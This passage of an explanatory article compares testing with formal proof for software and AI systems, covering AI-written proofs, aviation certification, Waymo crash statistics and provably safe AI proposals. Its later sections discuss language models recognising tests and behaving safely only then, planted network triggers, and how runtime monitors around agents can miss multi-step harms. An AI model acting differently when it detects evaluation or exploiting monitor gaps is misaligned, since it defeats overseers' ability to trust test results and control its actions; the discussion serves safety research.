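To see how much this matters for real libraries, they examined 29 of the 32 with publicly released proofs. On average, only 22.1% of the functions that each library offers to other programs appeared by name in the fuzz harnesses. For cJSON, which reads the JSON data format, the figure was 6.5%. These figures somewhat understate what the proofs cover, because a function named in a harness may call others that are not. But they also don't account for the order of calls, which exposes the fault in the example.

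The proposed remedy is a *verification harness*, which treats its input as a list of instructions: open a stream, read 17 bytes, read 40 more, close it. It skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash after such a call would be a bug in the client. A theorem about this harness covers every sequence of calls that a client could make within those rules. AI agents wrote harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The harnesses reached 89.3% of the functions on average.

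These harnesses are harder to prove things about, because the library's stored data now changes over an arbitrarily long series of calls. The proof needs an invariant, in this case that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. Lim and colleagues released their harnesses as open challenges for AI provers. They also ran them as ordinary fuzz tests and found new bugs, so working out what a proof should cover had already improved the tests.

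### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify the core cryptographic protections of the Signal protocol down to machine instructions. The protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and other applications. Proving only that the program doesn't crash would not be enough, because its users care mainly about whether anyone else can read their messages. A coding mistake can remove the protection of a sound protocol, and a proof about the design alone would not show this.

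People did more of the specifying in the Signal project than in the Anthropic project. According to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), researchers and several models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, audited the result and marked about 1% of it for a second look by a person. The project took four weeks.

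The proof is about 6.5 million lines long. Nobody has to read it all as long as Lean's checker is sound, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that the proof depends on. Those lines are three times the length of seL4's C code when its team first verified it.

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it examined. This may have been because the specifications were too weak to rule anything out, so the researchers tried the method on code with known flaws. They put two flaws that Signal had fixed long ago back into an isolated copy, and both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure (Schock, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*).

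That is stronger than a failed proof attempt, which may show only that the prover wasn't capable enough. The trial works like mutation testing, but with real faults instead of artificial ones. However, it used only two faults, and the people who wrote the specifications may have known about them.

The theorem covers a small harness program, not the application on anyone's phone. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind verified this harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, the library that contains the protocol. Group messaging, for example, is a separate part of that library. A proof about the protocol also cannot protect a message from malicious software that reads it off the screen. Finally, proofs about encryption normally assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an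 attacker to solve, which nobody has proved.

### Tests that check what a proof assumes

In several of these projects, testing did a job that the proof could not. As part of its work with Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write an interpreter for a subset of Python and prove that the interpreter follows a formal specification of the language. But the standard Python interpreter, CPython, is not based on that specification, so the specification might describe a slightly different language.

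The team therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the rest were known edge cases. At that rate, about 850 programs gave different results. The proof rules out a fault in the verified code, so each difference reflects either the specification or something outside the theorem. Testing the interpreter was thus a way to test the specification. The random programs are still only a sample, and programs that people write may combine features in ways that random ones rarely do.

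*Keel* (2026) directly compares a verified program with an unverified one on a smaller task. Keel is a verified checker for the proofs that eBPF programs could carry into the Linux kernel. Its developers fuzzed both Keel and BCF's checker, the unverified one from Sun's proposal, by feeding them about 64 million damaged proofs. Keel never crashed, hung, leaked memory or set off a sanitizer. In BCF's checker, the fuzzing exposed five of the faults that the developers list, including two that no other method had found, and some further failures.

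Keel also served as an oracle. The test program compared the two checkers step by step, and a person read each step that only the unverified one accepted to find out whether it was a fault or valid reasoning that Keel's specification doesn't include. The developers used fuzzing to check the assumptions behind Keel's proof, such as that the compiled C code behaves in real memory as their model of C predicts. They didn't expect it to strengthen the proof itself.

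A third arrangement divides the program into a part with proofs and a part without. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had an AI agent build software that imitates a simple RISC-V processor with 47 instructions. The agent put as much as possible into pure functions, which only compute results from their inputs, and proved properties of these functions in Rocq. For example, it proved that a jump instruction changes no register except the one meant to hold the return address. An ordinary C++ layer without a proof handles input, output and other contact with the outside world.

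The complete program then passed all 265 tests, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crash or hang. Those results are the only evidence that the C++ layer is correct. They are also the only evidence for the tool that translated the verified functions into C++, which the researchers assumed to be correct. A language model wrote the 265 tests, so they may reflect its errors in interpreting the requirements.

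### What the proofs cost

Before 2025, proving a program correct usually took far more work than writing it. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reports that the first version of the CompCert compiler took about three person-years. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times longer than the compiler.

AI has reduced the labour of writing proofs, though most of the comparisons rest on estimates. Lean (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, which checks how programs in that language share data. With Claude's help, this took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That would make the work four or five times faster. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, while a person still came up with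 new proof strategies. The post *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from the blockchain company category.xyz, describes a proof that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company would now expect AI agents to do over 95% of the work, but it hasn't tested this by repeating the proof.

| Project | What the proof establishes | Size of the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code of a kernel meets its specification | 23 lines per line of C | About 20 person-years |
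| CompCert | Compiled code does only what the source allows | 8 lines per line of compiler | About 3 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem | One fuzz harness never crashes on inputs under 64 MB | About 33 lines per machine instruction | A few weeks for 239 harnesses |
| AlphaProof Code | Selected security properties of one-to-one messaging | 6.5 million lines in all | 4 weeks |
| Fang and Xiong | Chosen properties of 47 processor instructions | 1,859 lines, including the program | 30 minutes |

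In the last column, the first two rows give human labour and the other three give calendar time, during which many AI agents may have been working at once. The rows also cover different properties, and proving that a program never crashes is a much smaller job than proving that it does everything it should. The table therefore does not show that AI can now do the seL4 proof in a few weeks.

Proofs written by AI are also long. A typical one in the Anthropic project takes about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, and the project's proofs total around 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). One line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so these proofs are considerably longer relative to the code than seL4's. Their length would be intolerable if people had to maintain them, but it matters less if an agent can write a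 new proof whenever the code changes. That would also remove much of the work that the seL4 team faced when one new feature required a person-year of proof repair.

Computing then replaces labour as the main expense. Lim and colleagues say that verification can be as routine as fuzzing only if the cost of generating proofs, among other things, comes down. That cost depends on how much text the model has to produce. Testing is cheap by comparison. The six CPU-years that Yang and colleagues spent on CompCert would take about five weeks on one 64-core machine. A fuzzing campaign is also useful no matter when it stops, whereas an unfinished proof guarantees nothing, although the attempt may have exposed faults.

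Kleppmann expects the fall in cost to change what people choose to verify, and would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. That requires a specification worth proving. The Anthropic project kept its costs low partly by reusing harnesses that developers had already written, but this reuse also led to the gaps that Lim and colleagues found.

### How a proof counts towards certification

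An aircraft developer who has proved a property of the software still has to persuade a certifier that the proof can replace tests. Under DO-178B, formal methods were only an "alternative method", so the developer had to negotiate how much a proof would count. DO-178C has had a formal methods supplement, DO-333, since 2011, and the FAA's 2017 guidance recognises it.

Under DO-333, an analysis counts as formal only if its notation has a precise mathematical meaning and its method is sound. The developer must also state and justify every assumption. A tool like Astrée can meet these conditions, unlike an ordinary bug-finder.

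DO-178C sets five objectives for testing the executable program. The program must meet its high-level requirements and handle abnormal inputs as those requirements demand. The same two objectives apply to the more detailed low-level requirements. The program must also be compatible with the computer that will run it. A proof can replace some or all of the testing for the first four objectives. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the compiler preserved the proven property, either by using a verified compiler or by analysing how the compiler translates each construction the program uses.

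Replacing tests with a proof removes the evidence on which structural coverage depends. Coverage measures what the tests ran, and a proof runs nothing. DO-333 therefore asks for other ways to find the problems that a coverage gap would have revealed. For the alarm that should sound if a pump is running and the pressure is high, or if someone presses the emergency button, they would work like this:

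- **Complete coverage of each requirement.** The proof has to deal with every case in the requirement. If it assumes that the pressure reading is never negative, someone has to verify that assumption.
- **A complete set of requirements.** The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. A set that specifies when the alarm sounds but not when it stays silent is incomplete, and an alarm that never stopped would satisfy it.
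- **No unintended data flow.** The alarm should depend on the pump, the pressure and the button, and on nothing else. If an analysis finds that the cabin temperature can also affect it, the developer has to explain why.
- **Detection of extraneous code, including dead and deactivated code.** The developer must look for it by review or analysis.

The last item is needed because a proof can succeed even if the program contains useless code. If nothing calls the fuel controller's old lamp test, every theorem about the heater remains true whether or not that code is there.

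Proofs cannot replace all tests on the target hardware, because a proof is about a model of the computer. The remaining tests check for problems such as interrupts that arrive at a bad moment, calculations that finish too late, memory that runs out, two devices competing for the same data bus, and wrong responses when a piece of hardware fails. seL4 and the Anthropic project rely on assumptions that similar problems will not occur. DO-333 in effect requires developers to test the places where the verified systems described earlier went wrong.

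### Airbus, Dassault and current practice

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how two French aircraft makers used proof in this way before the standard made it straightforward. Airbus engineers wrote the low-level requirements for some C functions as preconditions and postconditions, and a tool called Caveat tried to prove that each function met them. For part of the A380's software, these "unit proofs" replaced unit tests, which run one function at a time. Dassault Aviation concentrated on robustness, and used static analysis and proof in place of tests that feed abnormal values to flight control software.

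Moy and colleagues call formal verification a cost-effective alternative to testing at both aircraft makers. The five of them included an employee of each manufacturer and two people from companies that sell verification tools, so they were well placed to know but not disinterested. The savings also came from carefully chosen tasks. Small functions with clear requirements are well suited to proof, and unit testing them as thoroughly as the standard requires is expensive.

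Proof has since become more widely used, but it has not replaced testing. Airbus engineers have continued to develop the approach, and in 2018 they described a process that starts from requirements written in formal notation so that tools can automate more of the verification. CompCert has also been used in certified products. The German engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen adopted it for the software that controls emergency generators at nuclear power stations. To qualify it, the engineers had to address the steps that CompCert's proof does not cover, and used a separate tool to check that the finished executable matches the assembly code.

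Certifiers may accept AI-written proofs more readily than other AI work, because a proof checker can examine every step. DO-178C requires developers to *qualify* a tool, or show that it is dependable enough for its task, if they rely on its output without verifying it. Under that rule, the checker would need qualification, but the model that wrote the proof would not. The theorems would still have to address the aircraft's requirements, not only rule out software crashes.

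## Do the same arguments hold for trained AI models?

Developers create a neural network's behaviour by running a training algorithm instead of writing it line by line. The algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The arguments about counting and statistics don't depend on how a program was made, so they apply to neural networks too.

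A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take $256^{150{,}528}$ different values, a number with more than 360,000 digits. As with ordinary software, a right answer for one input doesn't guarantee a right answer for a similar one. *Formal methods + AI*, by Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, explains that noise too faint to see can change a network's answer from "dog" to "ostrich".

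The failure probability $\theta$ also has the same meaning for a trained model. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may cause a failure on one run and not on the next. Each input therefore has its own chance of failure, and $\theta$ is the average of those chances over the operational profile.

### How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the testing formula to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

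That is the minimum, because it assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they killed people 20% less often than human drivers do, developers would have to drive them 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at the same confidence. This would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the equivalent figure for injuries is 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before they released the cars.

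Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven almost exactly the minimum distance, mostly while carrying paying passengers. In September 2026 it published results for the 271.3 million miles it had driven without a human driver by the end of June. The table compares the number of crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

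| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the first row. At a true rate that averaged nine serious crashes over this distance, the fleet would have had three or fewer only about 2% of the time.

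The comparison is less certain than the arithmetic. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a careful driver may be smaller. The data cover surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. The count of serious crashes depends on police reports, and Waymo lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also points out that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that choose to publish their mileage.

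The data don't yet support a claim about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of 95% confidence, and one death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, and counts them together with serious injuries.

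Philip Koopman argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a discussion among safety engineers, that safety involves more than net failure rates, because a new technology might move risk from one group of people to another or drive negligently. Waymo's published figures allow a partial check of the first concern, since they show that injury crashes fell by more than 80% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike.

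### Which version drove those miles?

The 271.3 million miles span many software releases and several hardware generations. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, only the miles since the last change would count.

Waymo defends pooling the miles by saying that researchers often combine data this way, for example on emergency braking systems from several manufacturers, and that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but it doesn't settle whether the next release will be safe.

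Suppose the fleet drives five million miles a week and receives a new release every month, so that each release is used for about 22 million miles. Average human drivers would have four or five serious crashes over that distance, so a month without a serious crash would be good evidence that the release was safer than they are. But a release as deadly as the average driver would still have about a four in five chance of a month without a death.

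Miles driven on earlier versions might still count if the developer could show that a change affected only one function, which is sometimes possible with conventional code. But retraining a network can change every weight, and Galois notes that each training run produces a different model. The long record is therefore better evidence about how the company produces releases than about any particular release. It could support a prior belief about the next release, which conservative Bayesian inference could then combine with new test results.

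Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before collecting crash data on it, through a safety case that includes other kinds of evidence. In one study, for example, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided every crash in the role of the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them in the role of the driver who had to respond. These figures depend on the simulator's accuracy, but they provide evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for any to happen.

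### Does neuron coverage replace code coverage?

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead of code coverage, because a single image can run nearly all of a network's code. A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In the paper's experiments, ten random inputs ran all the code but covered at most about a third of the neurons.

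So neuron coverage at least varies from one test suite to another. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined whether higher coverage is better by adjusting existing methods for generating inputs that fool networks so that they raised neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers. This result is worse than the one for ordinary code coverage, which helped testers choose among existing tests for Java programs.

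Neuron coverage can't replace the structural coverage that DO-178C requires. When no test runs a branch of conventional code, an engineer can look for the requirement that the branch serves. A neuron that no test activates might be redundant, or it might respond to a rare hazard or to a trigger that an attacker planted, and usually nobody can tell which. Almost the whole network would also count as extraneous code, because individual weights don't trace to any requirement.

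Developers could instead try to trace the training data to requirements, but they don't yet have good ways to do this. The first research gap that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists on the subject is the need for better tools to specify and collect the data a learned component requires.

### Models that recognise tests

A statistical claim requires tests that resemble real use. A reactor protection system cannot distinguish a simulated pressure reading from a real one unless somebody builds in that ability, but a language model can often detect cues that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an exam-style question.

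*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats. The models studied date from 2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

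Recognition causes trouble only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests and always behaves safely on those. On the other tests, and in real use, it fails with probability $p$. Each test then exposes a failure with probability

$$(1-r)\,p,$$

so the tester needs $1/(1-r)$ times as many tests. If the model recognises 90% of them, the 4,603 clean tests needed to support a claim of one failure in a thousand become about 46,000. If it recognises them all, no number is enough. The tester usually doesn't know $r$ either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

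If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, its tests are an extreme case of Salako and Zhao's correlated tests. Testers then have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour during a test.

### What can anyone prove about a network?

A proof about the weights doesn't depend on which inputs the model thinks are tests. More than a dozen tools now attempt such proofs, and they compete every year on a shared set of problems. Many use the interval method described earlier. In a typical network, a neuron outputs its weighted total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1:

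$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = a + b.$$

Suppose the output $y$ must never exceed 1.5. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so the tool uses these intervals to compute a range of 0 to 2 for $y$ and raises an alarm. The alarm is false because $a$ and $b$ are never both positive, so $y$ never exceeds 1. If the tool treats negative and positive values of $x$ separately, it gets a range of 0 to 1 in each case and proves that $y$ stays within the limit.

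Every neuron that can switch between zero and a positive output may double the number of cases to check. With 300 such neurons, there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Good tools rule out most of these without examining them one by one.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applies mathematical proof to 45 networks of 300 neurons each, from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and recommends a manoeuvre. The paper proves for most of the networks that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never reports that there is no conflict. The proof covers every such encounter within the stated ranges of speed and distance, which no set of tests could do.

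The collision avoidance networks suit this method because they are small and their inputs have clear meanings. For a camera image, as Galois asks, how would anyone define in pixel values what makes something a stop sign instead of a tree? People use networks for such tasks precisely because they can't write the rule down. Verifiers therefore often prove a narrower property called *local robustness*. For a chosen image $x_0$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, it requires that

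$$\text{every pixel of } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(x_0).$$

In Gaudel's terms, this proves a uniformity hypothesis for a small region around one test. If a person confirms that the model labels $x_0$ correctly, then that label is correct for every input in the region. The proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign taken from another angle.

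These proofs can also rest on wrong assumptions about how the computer does arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports images that a network misclassified inside regions that a verifier had declared safe. The verifier did not account for rounding errors, much as Bentley's proof of binary search did not account for overflow.

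The exact methods are far from able to handle large language models. Interval methods also struggle, because the ranges they compute tend to widen from layer to layer until they rule nothing out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that no current technique could give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Researchers are trying weaker guarantees. A keynote talk listed in PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) presented ways to certify properties such as the security of generated code, and claimed that these generalise better than ordinary benchmarks. When such a certificate bounds a probability, the bound still depends on a stated distribution of prompts, which needs the same justification as an operational profile.

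### Could AI systems have to prove that they are safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to rely on proof much more widely. In *Provably safe systems*, they argue that people should build powerful AI only in forms that provably meet human requirements. Proof-carrying code is central to their proposal. Untrusted AI systems would supply the proofs, for designs and actions as well as programs. Their challenges for researchers include automating formal verification fully and proving upper limits on the probability of a bad outcome. The recent projects by Anthropic and DeepMind have gone a long way towards the first for certain kinds of program.

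Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a general scheme with three parts: a *world model* that predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the outputs meet the specification according to the model. An imaginary AI system that chooses insulin doses could work like this:

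- **World model.** One unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood glucose by between 30 and 60 points.
- **Safety specification.** Glucose must never fall below 70.
- **Verifier.** The reading is 150. One unit could bring it down to 90 at worst, so the verifier allows it. Two units could bring it down to 30, so the verifier rejects them.

The verifier never examines the network, so the scheme works even if nobody understands how the network chooses doses. The guarantee can also be weaker than a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proven bound on the probability of breaking the specification.

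In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark goes further and suggests not deploying the most powerful networks at all. People would instead use them to discover algorithms and write those algorithms as ordinary programs with proofs. Tegmark compares this to asking an expert who has found a better way to fly a rocket to write it as code instead of steering the rocket from on board. In tests Tegmark reports, AI systems given a specification produced a verified program in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The plan needs a specification for each task, so it suits flying a rocket better than recognising a stop sign. Tegmark conjectures that more capable networks will be able to express more of what they have learned as code.

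### Where would the world model come from?

In the insulin example, the proof relies on a model of the patient in which one unit lowers glucose by 60 points. If the patient has just exercised and one unit lowers it by 90, the model is wrong, and the dose that the verifier allowed will bring glucose down to 60 even though the proof is valid.

Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof that an AI system will do no harm would need a precise definition of harm and an accurate model of everything the system might affect. Neither exists for the threats that worry people most. For example, proving that a new strand of DNA is harmless would require formal rules for how it interacts with the human body, and biologists are far from having a complete set.

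Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete formal theory of everyday matter, and that engineers have formal models of materials, fluids and circuits based on it. He also argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems to be provably safe. He thinks testing will become inadequate as AI systems get better at attacking software. Test statistics describe typical inputs, but an attacker looks for rare inputs that nobody tested.

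The reply is convincing about software but much less so about biology. Nobody can calculate what a unit of insulin will do to a patient from the laws that govern atoms, because the calculation is far too large. Engineers instead use approximations that experiments support, and these hold only under the conditions of the experiments. When critics asked whether the aim was to prove that a brain-like system would always act safely, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI.

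Even that aim has limits. A proof can show that a program resists every attack in a defined class. Showing that the program never harms other systems is much harder, as one critic pointed out, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the general difficulty as a series of gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof can close the gap between specification and implementation, but the world model has to close the one between implementation and reality.

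### Verified software around an untrusted model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the principle that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any critical component. They consider this infeasible for learned models, so they would trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. One such component, a *guard*, checks the model's outputs and blocks dangerous ones, as the insulin verifier does.

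Rushby's calculation for a main system and a monitor shows how much a guard can help. Suppose tests show that the model proposes a dangerous dose at most once in 100 demands, which takes only 459 clean tests at 99% confidence. If the chance that the guard is imperfect is at most one in 1,000, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most one in 100,000. If the first figure is worthless because the model recognised the tests, the chance is still at most one in 1,000, because a perfect guard blocks every dangerous dose however often the model proposes one.

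However, a guard can only block dangers it can detect. An insulin guard needs one glucose reading. A guard for a car has to detect pedestrians, which usually takes another learned model, and that model may miss the same pedestrian as the model it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest ways to reduce the trust such guards require, including using different kinds of sensors and models, and defining narrow operating conditions that are easier to assess one by one.

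For AI agents that act through software, the guard can monitor more of what matters. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests proving properties of AI-written code, of the conventional software around a model, and of measures to contain it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also uses formal verification to help show that containment holds, provided that the verified model of the system matches the system in use. For instance, a developer might prove that an agent's programs can't open a network connection, without claiming anything about what the agent would do with one.

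*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies of such methods and found that monitoring agents as they run was the most mature method, and the only one with demonstrated use in real products. But these monitors look at most a few steps ahead. If an agent has permission to delete a backup and later to delete the original, a monitor that checks each step separately would allow both. In a test of agents handling customer transactions, a monitor stopped most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still didn't reliably complete their tasks safely.
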